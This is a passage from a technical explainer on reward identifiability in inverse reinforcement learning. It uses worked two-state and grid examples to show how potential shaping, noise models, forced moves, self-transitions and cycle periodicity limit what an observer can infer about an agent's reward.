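| 0 | 1.221 | −1.386 | −1.386 | −0.571 | 0.528 |

In the first row all values are zero, so each action's $Q_\lambda$ equals its reward. The exponentials of the four rewards are 0.25, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, which are the observed probabilities.

For the second row, staying in A has $Q_\lambda = -1.286 + 0.9 \times 1 = -0.386$, and leaving it has $Q_\lambda = 0.712$. Their exponentials are about 0.68 and 2.04, which sum to 2.72. The agent therefore stays with probability $0.68/2.72 = 0.25$, and the value of A is $\log 2.72 = 1$, as the theorem requires. In B, staying has $Q_\lambda = -0.693$ and switching has $Q_\lambda = -1.593 + 0.9 \times 1 = -0.693$, so the agent chooses each with probability 0.5.

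These rewards give quite different accounts of the agent. In the first row it simply prefers switching to staying when it is in A, and neither state is worth more than the other. In the second it likes switching out of A even more, but A is the better place to be, which holds it back. In the third it has no preference between the two acts in A and leaves because B is worth more. All three fit perfectly, and more observation of the same process can't separate them. (No state-only reward fits, because an agent with such a reward would choose B equally often from both states.)

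The reward in the first row is $\lambda \log \pi$, and the same formula works for any policy with positive probabilities. An agent with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead. Rawat and Rust call this reward a trivial estimator because it fits observed behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward.

### The same result in economics

Economists had found the same ambiguity earlier in their version of the model, which replaces the entropy bonus with private payoffs called taste shocks. Rawat and Rust show that $-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is then the average shock to an action when the agent chooses it. In the example, the agent rarely stays in A. The shock to staying averages 1.386 when the agent stays, compared with 0.288 for switching when it switches. The first average is larger because the agent takes an action with a poor reward only when the shock to it is large.

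Rust showed in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes* (1994) that such models are generally not identified. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out exactly how far they are from being identified, for an agent that chooses in two periods and any continuous distribution of shocks. They start from Hotz and Miller's (1993) result that an observer who knows the distribution can convert choice probabilities into differences between the values of actions. For Gumbel shocks, each difference is the logarithm of the odds.

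Magnac and Thesmar prove that only one set of rewards fits the data once the observer has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the agent's present and future preferences for one reference action. Changing any of these gives different rewards that fit equally well. If the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution, one number per state remains undetermined in each period. On an infinite horizon this gives $n$ free numbers, as in the theorem of Cao and colleagues, whether or not the shocks are Gumbel. With another known distribution, a different function of the probabilities replaces $\lambda \log \pi$, and $v$ remains free.

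They also identify a quantity that the ambiguity doesn't affect. The observer can recover the difference in value between two plans that begin in the same state. In the first, the agent takes some action now, the reference action next, and then behaves optimally. In the second, it takes the reference action both times and then behaves optimally.

With "stay" as the reference action in the two-state example, leaving A and then staying in B is worth 1.72 more than staying in A twice under all three rewards in the table. Shaping changes the value of every plan from a given state by the same amount, so it preserves this difference. But it can change the difference in value between starting in A and starting in B, and the difference between the immediate rewards of two actions, so the observer can't recover either. If the model assumed that the agent ignores the future, the observer could also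 recover the difference in immediate rewards.

### Continuous states and actions

Cao and colleagues proved their theorem for finitely many states and actions, and expected it to carry over to continuous ones with some technical care. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend it in this way for processes that last a fixed number of steps and have a reward that can vary from step to step. The state and action spaces can be very general, such as the joint angles and motor forces of a robot arm.

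A new ambiguity can appear when the agent's position varies continuously. The agent may have no chance of landing exactly on a given point, so the reward there can take any value without affecting what the observer sees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to the rewards of state-action combinations that occur with probability zero. These combinations do not depend on the reward, because an entropy-regularised agent spreads its choices over all available actions whatever the reward. The observer can therefore work them out from the starting distribution and the transitions before watching the agent.

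The potential is now a function on a continuous space, so it usually has infinitely many free values. Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and estimate only the weights. For such rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the combinations of weights that behaviour can't determine are exactly the directions in which their estimation loss has zero curvature. These directions are the same for all weights, so the observer can find them without knowing the true reward.

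### The extra information depends on the noise model

Randomness alone reveals nothing about the gaps. Suppose an agent with two actions follows a rule close to one that learning algorithms commonly use for exploration, taking the better action 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, however large the gap between them. An observer who mistook this agent for an entropy-regularised one with $\lambda = 1$ would infer a gap of $\log 9$, about 2.2, in every state, even if the true gaps were a thousandth or a thousand. The entropy-regularised agent is more informative only because it chooses the worse action less often as the gap grows, and the observer has to know exactly how the frequency depends on the gap.

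Suppose first that the form of the noise is right but its scale $\lambda$ is unknown. Multiplying the reward and $\lambda$ by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so $n+1$ numbers are now free instead of $n$ (unless the agent chooses evenly among all actions everywhere). The observer still learns the ratios between gaps, which an exactly optimal agent would not reveal. The observer can also predict the same agent with the same noise without knowing the scale, because only the ratio of reward to $\lambda$ affects its choices. The scale does matter when comparing agents. If one leaves A 71% of the time and another 86%, the second may care twice as much about being in B, or it may care equally and be half as noisy.

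The observer learns much less if the scale varies from state to state, as it may when people choose carefully in some situations and carelessly in others. With a separate unknown $\lambda$ for each state, the observer can no longer compare gaps across states. If there are only two actions, each state has just one gap, so the observer learns only which action is better or that the two tie. For a process like the two-state one or the grid, this is no more than an exactly optimal agent would reveal. Magnac and Thesmar leave this case out of their main analysis, but note that it would increase the ambiguity further.

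The gaps inferred from choice frequencies also depend on the shape of the noise. The table below converts the same frequencies into gaps under two assumed shapes, with independent shocks of equal variance in both cases.

| How often the agent takes the better of two actions | Gap if the shocks are Gumbel | Gap if the shocks are normal |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.22 |
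| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.61 |

No change of scale would make the two columns agree. The disagreement is small for ordinary choices and grows for rare ones, which are also the hardest to measure. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a 2021 survey, points out that the noise distribution also describes the agent's uncertainty about its own future payoffs, so a wrong distribution distorts the value of future states too. An observer with the wrong noise model should not expect the true reward to be in the set the theorem describes.

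Researchers rarely base the choice of Gumbel shocks on evidence. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say it is appealing because it gives simple formulas, which normal shocks do not. The 2022 paper *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* replaces the single Gumbel distribution with a mixture of several, which can exactly reproduce the choice probabilities of any other shock distribution. It also shows that the standard model can give misleading results when the shocks are not Gumbel, especially about what the agent would do in circumstances the data don't cover.

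According to *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016), an observer who knows only that the noise varies continuously can never identify the reward and the noise distribution exactly in a process with finitely many states. Norets and Tang derived bounds on the combinations of the two that fit the observed probabilities. In the two-state example, an observer who knew only that the noise is the same in both states could conclude that the advantage of switching over staying is larger in A than in B, but not by how much.

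If some feature of the state varies continuously, the observer can replace an assumption about the shape of the noise with other assumptions. The observer can trace out that shape from how the choice probabilities change with the feature. The 2016 paper proves that this can identify the model if the feature varies widely enough and the observer fixes the location and scale of the noise. *Identification of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models with Nonparametric Distribution of Unobservables* (Chen, 2017) gives conditions that also work on an infinite horizon, but assumes that the reward of one action follows a known formula with a few unknown parameters.

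All of this assumes that the noise is drawn afresh at every step. Suppose the observer pools records from many people in the two-state process, of whom three quarters always leave A and one quarter always stay. The pooled frequency of leaving is 75%, as in the worked example, but nobody is choosing at random, and the inferred gap of 1.10 describes neither group. Magnac and Thesmar study a version of this problem with two hidden types of agent. They find that even when the observer knows the shock distribution and the discount factor, one type's behaviour can be almost anything, as long as the other type's behaviour offsets it in the pooled data.

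## How do self-transitions, blocked regions and forced moves hide reward changes?

The optimal behaviour of an entropy-regularised agent leaves one number per state free in a state-action reward, whatever the transitions are. If the reward depends only on the state, fewer numbers may stay free, and how many depends on the transitions. Only the harmless constant stays free in the two-state process, while the four-cell grid has a second free number.

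Two state-only rewards $R$ and $R'$ that produce the same behaviour must differ by an averaged shaping term, just as state-action rewards do. So some function $w$ on the states satisfies

$$R'(s) - R(s) = w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s')$$

for every state and every action. The number $w(s)$ is the amount by which $s$ is worth more under $R'$ than under $R$, so $w$ is the negative of the shaping potential. The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the right-hand side can't either. If $\gamma$ is above zero, the expected value of $w$ at the next state must therefore be the same for every action that the agent could take in $s$. Kang states the same condition in terms of the potential. Any $w$ that satisfies it gives a hidden change, and there are no others. Such a change shifts the prospects of all the actions in a state equally, which gives the agent no reason to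 choose differently.

The observer can check whether a state-only reward is possible at all. Under such a reward, the odds between two actions $a$ and $b$ depend only on where they lead:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, v(s').$$

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if some function $v$ solves all these equations. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $n(k-1)$ independent comparisons for $n$ unknowns, and many policies fail this test. In the grid, for instance, a state-only reward requires the agent to choose cell 2 over cell 4 with the same odds from cell 1 as from cell 3. An agent that likes to move clockwise goes to cell 2 from cell 1 but to cell 4 from cell 3, so no state-only reward explains its behaviour. For such cases Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares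 solution, which in a certain sense makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action.

### Linked states

When transitions are deterministic, $w$ must have the same value at all the states the agent can move to from $s$ in one step. Two states are linked if different actions lead to them from a common state, or if a chain of such pairs joins them. Linked states form classes, some of which may contain only one state. The function $w$ must be constant on each class but is otherwise unrestricted. Different choices of $w$ always give different rewards, so the reward has as many free dimensions as there are classes.

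If there is only one class, the observer recovers the reward up to a constant. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced this condition, which they called decomposability, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Cao and colleagues prove that for deterministic transitions the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

States that different actions can reach from a common state belong to the same class, so the agent's possible next states are always in one class. The agent therefore chooses only among members of the same class at each step, and its behaviour shows how states compare within a class but not across classes.

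This also gives a method for constructing hidden changes. Raising the value of every state in one class by $x$ adds $\gamma x$ to the discounted future value of any state that leads into the class, so that state's reward must fall by $\gamma x$ to compensate. The reward therefore rises by $x$ in a state that is only in the class, falls by $\gamma x$ in a state that only leads into it, and rises by $(1-\gamma)x$ in a state that does both. Cao and colleagues give the same method on a different scale. The table shows the resulting changes for five structures with $\gamma = 0.9$.

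| Structure | Class whose value rises | Rise in value | States that lead there | Hidden change of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor state F always leads to G, which has no other entrance | G | 1 | F | +1 on G, −0.9 on F |
| End state T, entered only through corridor state C | T | 10 | C and T | +1 on T, −9 on C |
| Room with no connection to the rest | the room | 10 | the room | +1 throughout the room |
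| Start state that the agent never revisits | the start | 1 | none | +1 on the start |
| Four-cell grid | one diagonal | 1 | the other diagonal | +1 on one diagonal, −0.9 on the other |

(The row for the room assumes that all its states are linked to one another.)

### Forced moves

A forced move creates no links, because the agent has nothing to choose between. Every action in corridor state F leads to G on the next step, so only the total $R(F) + \gamma R(G)$ affects the agent's decision to enter F. The observer can't tell how that total is divided between the two states.

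Suppose a train takes two hours and makes no stops. An observer can use the number of people who board to judge how they value the trip as a whole. But a miserable first hour followed by a delightful second one could attract as many passengers as two dull hours. If the train is also the only way to reach the village at the end of the line, the observer can't separate the pleasure of the ride from the pleasure of arriving.

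The ambiguity grows with the length of the corridor. If $m$ forced states follow one another and the agent can enter only at the first, their rewards keep $m - 1$ degrees of freedom, because behaviour at the entrance depends on the $m$ rewards only through their discounted total. If the state at the far end can be reached only through the corridor, there is one more degree of freedom.

A second entrance to G removes the freedom only if the agent has an alternative there. If G is also one of two exits from a junction, the agent's choice at the junction links G to the other exit. If the second entrance is another corridor, subtracting 0.9 from the reward in both corridor states still hides the change. According to Kang, deterministic systems with little branching routinely fail the condition that all states be linked.

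In the extreme case, the agent's actions never affect its next state. Every policy then has the same value function under a given state-only reward, as Skalse and Abate note. An entropy-regularised agent therefore chooses every action with equal probability, whatever that reward is, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

More often, the agent controls only part of the state. Suppose the state consists of a tourist's location and the weather, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. The tourist's actions don't affect the weather, so any function $w$ that depends only on the weather satisfies the condition. We can add a bonus of any size for sunny days without changing what the tourist does. The observer can still learn that the tourist prefers the beach to the museum when the sun shines, because the tourist chooses between them. *Identifiability and generalizability from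 multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a variable like the weather exogenous and proves that it prevents the observer from recovering the reward up to a constant, however many agents the observer watches.

### Self-transitions

An optional self-transition links a state to its neighbours. If the agent in X can either stay or move to Y, then different actions lead to X and to Y from a common state. The agent's choice shows what being in X is worth compared with being next door, which is exactly the comparison that a grid without self-transitions never offers. If the agent can stay in every state and can get from any state to any other, all the states are linked. Fu and colleagues mention adding self-transitions as one way to satisfy their condition. (On a finite horizon, a self-transition can help for another reason, because it changes when the agent can reach each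 state.)

The two-state process has a "stay" action in both states, so it has only one class. In the running example, the log-odds of leaving A were 0.9. Dividing by $\gamma$ shows that B is worth 1 more than A. Since the same moves are available from both states, this difference can only come from the rewards, so the observer recovers $R(B) - R(A) = 1$ exactly.

A compulsory self-transition is a forced move and links nothing. The most common example is an end state T, where the agent stays forever whatever it does. Suppose the only way into T is corridor state C, from which the agent can't turn back. When $\gamma = 0.9$, an extra reward of 1 per step in T is worth 10 on arrival in T and 9 one step earlier, in C. Subtracting 9 from the reward of C cancels this extra value. An observer who sees the agent head for C therefore can't tell whether it is going there for a large reward in C or for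 a small reward at every step in T.

If the agent in C could turn back, T would be linked to the state it could turn back to, and the observer would learn how the two states compare. Prior knowledge can also rule out hidden changes. In many tasks the observer knows that the agent earns nothing after the task ends, so $R(T)$ is zero and any hidden change must leave it at zero. Because $T$ leads only to itself, the change in its reward is $(1-\gamma)\,w(T)$, so $w(T)$ must also be zero. If T is linked to all the other states, $w$ is then zero everywhere, and the observer recovers even the constant.

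### Blocked regions

The observer never sees what the agent would do in a state that the agent can't reach from where it starts. Skalse and colleagues prove that the trajectories of an entropy-regularised agent reveal as much about the reward as its whole policy would, except that rewards in unreachable parts of the process can take any values. A blocked region can also remove links. If the only state that offers a choice between X and Y is in the blocked region, the observer never sees that choice and can't use it to compare X with Y, even if both are reachable.

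Watching another agent with the same reward inside the blocked region only partly solves the problem. Suppose two rooms have no door between them and the observer watches one agent in each. If the states within each room are linked, the observer recovers the rewards up to a separate constant for each room. Neither agent can move to the other room, so the observer can't tell which room is better.

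Even a one-way door would settle this if an agent in the first room can choose whether to go through it, since that choice links a state in one room to a state in the other. A forced corridor into a room that the agent can't leave would not. The observer could then add 1 to every state in the room and subtract 9 from the corridor, exactly as with an end state. (An end state is in effect a room with a single cell.)

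A start state that the agent never revisits has no entrance, so its reward can change without compensation elsewhere. The agent collects that reward once, before any of its decisions could affect it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that all states can be linked only if each is the successor of at least one state, and that many environments have random outcomes or do not link all their states.

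States that the agent could reach but avoids are a different matter, and arise only if the agent is exactly optimal. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in such states may vary greatly, though not arbitrarily, because they mustn't make it worthwhile for the agent to go there. Take the two-state process with an agent that starts in B and stays there, and ask what the observer learns about A:

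- If the switch in B doesn't exist, A is unreachable and $R(A)$ can be anything.
- If the switch exists and an exactly optimal agent never uses it, $R(A)$ is at most $R(B)$, but it could be lower by a thousandth or by a million.
- An entropy-regularised agent uses the switch now and then, and how often it does so gives $R(B) - R(A)$ exactly.

When the agent avoids a larger region, the upper limit applies to the best plan through the region, not to each state separately. One state there could have an enormous reward if the agent had to cross a state with a very low reward to reach it. The limit is even weaker for transition rewards, which Skalse and colleagues use, because a penalty for moving from B to A can cancel any value that A has.

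### The four-cell grid

From cell 1 the agent can move to cell 2 or cell 4, which links cells 2 and 4. From cell 2 it can move to cell 1 or cell 3, which links cells 1 and 3. Cell 3 allows the same moves as cell 1, and cell 4 the same moves as cell 2, so they add no new links. The two diagonals of the grid are therefore its two classes, and the grid has two free numbers.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, let $w$ be 1 on cells 1 and 3 and 0 on cells 2 and 4. The hidden change then adds 1 to the rewards of cells 1 and 3 and subtracts 0.9 from those of cells 2 and 4. An agent that starts in cell 1 gains 1, then loses 0.9, which is discounted to 0.81. The next step adds 1, also discounted to 0.81, which cancels that loss. Later steps cancel in pairs in the same way, so every trajectory from cell 1 gains exactly 1, whatever moves the agent makes. From cell 2, the second step's gain of 1, discounted to 0.9,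 cancels the first step's loss of 0.9, and this pattern repeats, so every trajectory gains exactly 0.

Adding 1 to the reward in cells 1 and 3 without changing the other two is also hidden. The agent must change diagonals at every step, so it spends every second step in cell 1 or 3 whatever it does, and the bonus doesn't affect which actions are best. The change raises the value of cells 1 and 3 by about 5.26 and the value of cells 2 and 4 by about 4.74.

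A randomising agent reveals the difference in reward between the two cells on each diagonal. Cells 2 and 4 lead to the same places, so the log odds that the agent in cell 1 picks cell 2 over cell 4 are $\gamma\,(R(2) - R(4))/\lambda$. Choices in cells 2 and 4 reveal $R(1) - R(3)$ in the same way. An exactly optimal agent reveals only the signs of these two differences. Neither agent reveals how the rewards of neighbouring cells compare.

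One optional self-transition is enough to remove the extra freedom. In many gridworlds, an agent that walks into an outer wall stays where it is. If this is possible only in cell 1, the agent there can choose among cells 1, 2 and 4. This links the diagonals, so only the constant change remains hidden, and the change of +1 and −0.9 does not. If all the original rewards are zero, an exactly optimal agent was indifferent before the change. Now the agent in cell 1 can collect 10 by walking into the wall forever, but would get only 1 by leaving at once and never using the wall again.

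The same holds for larger grids. On a chessboard where the agent moves horizontally or vertically and can't stay still, the black squares and the white squares form separate classes. An observer of a randomising agent recovers 62 of the 64 numbers but can't compare rewards on black squares with rewards on white ones. One wall that the agent can bump into, or one diagonal move, would link the two classes.

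### Random outcomes

If actions have random outcomes, the condition on $w$ applies to averages, so linked states may no longer share the same $w$. Suppose the agent has the same two actions in each of three states, X, Y and Z. The safe action always leads to Y, and the risky one leads to X or Z with equal probability. The condition requires only that $w(Y)$ be the average of $w(X)$ and $w(Z)$. Adding 1 to the reward of Z and subtracting 1 from that of X satisfies it. The observer learns how $R(Y)$ compares with the average of $R(X)$ and $R(Z)$, but two of the three rewards can still be chosen freely.

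Fu and colleagues stated their theorem for random transitions too. They call two states linked if some state can reach both in one step, even through the same action. In their proof, they correctly derive that the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. They then conclude that all the possible next states must have the same potential, which follows when transitions are deterministic but not when they are random. In the example above, all three states are linked in their sense, yet the reward has a hidden change.

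Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues did not state the role of the actions precisely, and that on some readings the condition is too weak. In their counterexample, the agent has only one action, and that action can lead from any state to any other. All the states are then linked, but there is nothing to learn from an agent that never makes a choice. (Fu and colleagues also prove a separate result about their own algorithm, for which they assume deterministic transitions.)

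The grid gives another counterexample if every move fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was. Each cell then has a self-transition, and all the cells are linked in the sense of Fu and colleagues. But every move has an even chance of changing the agent's diagonal, so the agent still can't influence which diagonal it will be on next, and a bonus for one diagonal stays hidden. To reveal such a bonus, a self-transition has to be one the agent can choose.

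The condition on $w$ is that $(P_a - P_{a_0})w = 0$ for every action $a$, where $a_0$ is a fixed reference action and each row of $P_a$ gives the probabilities of the next states from one state under action $a$. Cao and colleagues prove that, if some state-only reward fits, the observer can recover it up to a constant exactly when the only vectors $w$ that meet this condition are constant.

To count the free dimensions, one can stack the matrices vertically and subtract the rank of the result from $n$. A rank of $n - 1$ leaves only the constant. The grid has rank 2, and letting the agent bump into a wall in cell 1 raises it to 3. The test uses only the transitions, so the observer can run it before watching the agent.

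Cao and colleagues also give a condition under which the simple rule about classes still works. In each state, the agent must have as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as there are possible next states. The observer can then use weighted combinations of the actions to isolate the value of each next state, as if each had its own action. In the example with the safe and risky actions, adding a third action that always leads to X would satisfy the condition.

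This rank condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since comparisons in different states can make up for one another. Two actions give $n$ equations, and only $n - 1$ independent ones are needed. If all the transition probabilities were drawn at random, two actions would therefore almost certainly be enough, even if every action could lead to every state. Hidden changes of state-only rewards come from special structure in the transitions, such as forced moves or outcomes the agent can't influence, not from randomness alone.

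*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which every action in every state leads to each of the $n$ states with probability $1/n$. One state has a reward 10 higher than the rest, but no action makes the agent more likely to reach it. The agent therefore maximises its entropy bonus by choosing uniformly, just as it would if the reward were constant. All the matrices $P_a - P_{a_0}$ are zero, so the rank is zero and all $n$ numbers are free.

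Kim and colleagues use this process to correct what they regard as a common misconception, that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the product of the exponential of its total reward and the probabilities of its random transitions. This formula would make trajectories through the good state more likely than others of the same length, but no policy can produce such a distribution here. The formula holds when transitions are deterministic, because the agent can then select any possible trajectory.

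A process can also barely pass the rank test. Suppose walking into the wall in cell 1 keeps the agent there only 1% of the time and otherwise sends it to cell 2. The diagonals are linked in theory, but the choice between walking into the wall and going straight to cell 2 affects the agent's prospects only a hundredth as much as when the wall always stops it. The observer therefore needs roughly 10,000 times as many visits to compare the diagonals with the same precision. For this reason, Cao and colleagues advise checking how close the equations are to losing rank, which the singular values of the matrix measure.

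### If the agent is exactly optimal

All of these reward changes also stay hidden when the agent is exactly optimal, because shaping leaves the optimality gaps unchanged. An optimal agent's behaviour hides other changes too. All the states in the two-state process are linked, but an observer who sees an optimal agent go to B and stay there learns only that $R(B) \ge R(A)$. Linking the states is no longer enough to recover the reward, and in larger processes it isn't enough even to recover it up to a constant and a positive scale.

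The links do still matter. In Ng and Russell's inequalities, a change $d$ of the reward can have any size and either sign only if it turns every inequality into an equation:

$$(P_{\text{best}} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\text{best}})^{-1} d = 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

If we write $w$ for $(I - \gamma P_{\text{best}})^{-1} d$, this means that the expected $w$ at the next state is the same for every action, which is the condition we started from. So the changes that a randomising agent hides are exactly those that an optimal agent's behaviour doesn't limit in either direction.

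Other changes may stay hidden only in one direction or only up to a certain size. In the grid, the reward of a whole diagonal can rise or fall by any amount. But if the agent prefers cell 2 to cell 4, $R(4)$ on its own can rise only as far as $R(2)$.

### What changes with state-action rewards

With state-action rewards, links no longer reduce the ambiguity. To hide an extra reward in some state, the observer has to subtract something one step earlier. With a state-only reward, every action in the earlier state loses the same amount, which is why it matters whether those actions all lead to the same class. A state-action reward always lets the observer penalise only the actions that lead to the state with the extra reward, so every state keeps its own free number. Adding an optional self-transition to every cell of the grid would still leave four free numbers.

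The observer's conclusions about the reward therefore depend mostly on the state-only assumption, so the observer can't treat it as a technical convenience. An agent can also pass the test for a state-only reward when its reward isn't state-only. The agent that earned 9 for moving to B and lost 9 for leaving it passes the test, and an observer who assumes a state-only reward will wrongly conclude that it earns 1 for each step begun in B, because nothing in its behaviour reveals the error.

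Forced moves are unhelpful when the reward depends only on the state, but they become informative when it also depends on the action. If every action in a state has the same outcome, the agent's prospects are the same whichever it takes, so any preference must come from the immediate rewards. The passengers on the train can't affect when it arrives, but they can choose whether to read or sleep. If they are entropy-regularised, $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the odds of reading rather than sleeping equals the immediate reward for reading minus the immediate reward for sleeping. The same is true of every state in the uniformly random process of Kim and colleagues, where the observer learns how all the actions in a state compare but can't compare one state with another.

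## When do cycle lengths decide whether the reward can be recovered?

So far the randomising agent has acted forever. It follows the same policy at every step, and its behaviour determines a state-action reward only up to one free number per state. But many tasks end at a known time, like a working shift. If the agent knows when its task ends, an observer can sometimes recover the state-action reward up to a constant. Kim and colleagues worked out when this is possible in processes with deterministic transitions. If the agent can get from any state to any other and has enough time, the answer depends only on the lengths of the cycles, which are routes from a state back to itself.

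Suppose the agent makes $T$ decisions and earns nothing after the last one. Its reward function stays the same, but its policy can change because it has fewer steps left to plan for. An observer of many such episodes sees what the agent does with $T$ decisions left, with $T-1$ left, and so on down to one. This is like watching $T$ agents that have the same reward function but plan different numbers of steps ahead.

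### The last decision

In the two-state process, a reward of 1 for each step begun in B leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 9 for moving to B and −9 for leaving it, if the agent acts forever. The table shows what happens with a deadline, for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$.

| Decisions left | Chance of leaving A if being in B earns 1 | Chance of leaving A if moving to B earns 9 and leaving it costs 9 |
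|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 99.99% |

On its last decision, the first agent gains nothing by moving to B, because it will never begin a step there. The second agent receives its reward of 9 for the move itself, so it almost always moves. The two agents behave identically at every earlier step.

The second reward is the first one after potential shaping, with a potential of 10 in B and 0 in A. Shaping changes the total reward of a trajectory by $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. With a deadline, the first term no longer vanishes, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end. When transitions are deterministic, shaping leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged only if all the states the agent could end in from a given start have the same potential. The result of Kim and colleagues doesn't conflict with the theorem that the potential is always free, because that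 theorem concerns agents that never reach a last decision.

The deadline helps only if the reward stays the same over time. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward may vary from step to step, the observer can choose a separate potential for each step and set it to zero at the end. This leaves one free number per state and step, or $nT$ in all. In the example, the observer could attribute the second agent's last decision to a change in its reward just before the end.

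The observer must also know the agent's reward for its final state. If this reward is unknown, lowering it by $\Phi$ cancels the leftover term, so the observer again cannot determine the potential. The agent, in turn, must know when the process will end. If each step instead has the same chance of being the last, the risk of ending acts like a lower discount factor, so the agent's policy does not change over time and the observer learns no more than on an infinite horizon.

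### From whole trajectories to single rewards

Kim and colleagues first ask about weak identifiability, which means that behaviour determines the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant shared by all trajectories from the same start. They then ask about strong identifiability, which means that behaviour determines the reward of each state-action pair, up to a single constant.

With deterministic transitions, a known starting state and $\lambda = 1$, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The log-ratio of two trajectories' probabilities is therefore the difference between their total rewards, so the process is always weakly identifiable. The observer then has to work out the individual rewards from the totals. Kim and colleagues compare this to network tomography, in which engineers infer the delay on each link from measurements along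 whole paths.

If there is no discounting, the total is a sum of rewards weighted by how often each state-action pair occurs. For an agent that starts in A and makes two decisions in the two-state process, the counts are:

| Trajectory | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch, stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
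| Switch, switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The observer can set the reward for staying in A to zero, which fixes the free constant. Comparing the first two trajectories gives the reward for switching out of A, and the other two then give both rewards in B. Two decisions are therefore enough to determine the reward, whereas an infinitely long observation would leave two numbers free.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with one starting state, no discounting and weak identifiability, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $nk$, the number of state-action pairs. This condition is hard to check directly because the number of trajectories grows very quickly with the horizon.

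### Why cycle lengths matter

To avoid listing trajectories, Kim and colleagues draw a graph with one vertex for each state-action pair. An arrow leads from one pair to another if the first pair's action can take the agent to the second pair's state. They call the graph coverable if, from some starting vertex, the agent can reach every vertex in exactly the same number of steps.

Their main theorem concerns strongly connected graphs, where the agent can get from any vertex to any other. If a process with such a graph is weakly identifiable, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant at long enough horizons exactly when the graph is coverable. A horizon twice the number of steps needed to cover the graph is always enough.

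The agent must be able to end in every state. Otherwise, the observer could give any potential to a state where the agent never ends, and the leftover term would still be the same for every trajectory. The harder part of the proof is showing that, given enough time, no other changes to the reward stay hidden.

Whether the agent can be in any state it chooses at the deadline depends on the lengths of the cycles. If it can go around one cycle in 2 steps and another in 3, it can combine them to use up any number of steps from 2 upwards before heading for its destination, so it can arrive exactly at the deadline. If every cycle has an even length, it can return to a given state only after an even number of steps, so it can arrive at its destination at only half of the possible times.

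A graph is aperiodic if no number above 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles. Kim and colleagues prove that a strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic. So in a strongly connected deterministic process, the reward can be recovered up to a constant at long enough horizons exactly when the graph is aperiodic.

In a periodic process, the cycle lengths have a greatest common divisor $p$ of at least 2. The states form $p$ layers, and every move leads from one layer to the next, with the last layer leading back to the first. Cao and colleagues show that the reward can then be changed without changing the agent's choices, by adding $c$ throughout one layer and subtracting $c/\gamma$ throughout the next. An agent that gains $c$ now loses $c/\gamma$ one step later, which discounting reduces to $c$, so the loss cancels the gain. The deadline may fall between the gain and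 the loss, but it does so for every trajectory from the same start, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

The four-cell grid has period 2, and its layers are the two diagonals, so a bonus for one diagonal stays hidden however long the episode lasts. The deadline does still help. An observer who sees episodes start in every cell is left with two free numbers in the state-action reward, where an infinite horizon would leave four. (If all episodes start in the same cell and have the same length, a third number stays free, because the agent always makes its last decision on the same diagonal.)

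The observer's description of the state can alone produce a long period. Suppose each step lasts a day and the state includes the day of the week. Every cycle then takes a multiple of seven steps. The observer can't learn how much the agent likes Saturdays compared with Mondays, because the agent can't skip either day or get more of one in the same number of days.

### One self-transition

A self-transition is a cycle of length 1, so if a graph has one, its cycle lengths have no common divisor greater than 1. A single self-transition therefore makes the graph of a strongly connected deterministic process aperiodic.

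A night watchman walks a one-way circuit of 20 points and may pause at only one of them, the gate. On an infinite horizon, the pause links only the gate and the next point, so even a reward that depends only on the state still has 19 free parameters. But if his shift ends at a known time, how long he waits at the gate determines where he finishes, so the observer can compare all 20 points.

How well this works in practice depends on discounting. The last point on the circuit is 19 moves from the gate, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its reward affects a decision at the gate only 14% as much as an immediate reward would. Decisions made long before the deadline reveal almost nothing that infinite-horizon decisions wouldn't, so the observer needs many complete episodes rather than one long one.

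Kim and colleagues check whether a strongly connected graph is aperiodic using an algorithm that Eric Denardo published in 1977. Its running time is proportional to the number of arrows. The algorithm starts at any vertex and finds the shortest distance from it to every other vertex. For each arrow from $u$ to $v$, it then calculates the distance to $u$, plus 1, minus the distance to $v$. The greatest common divisor of these numbers is the period. In the grid, every arrow gives 0 or 2, so the period is 2.

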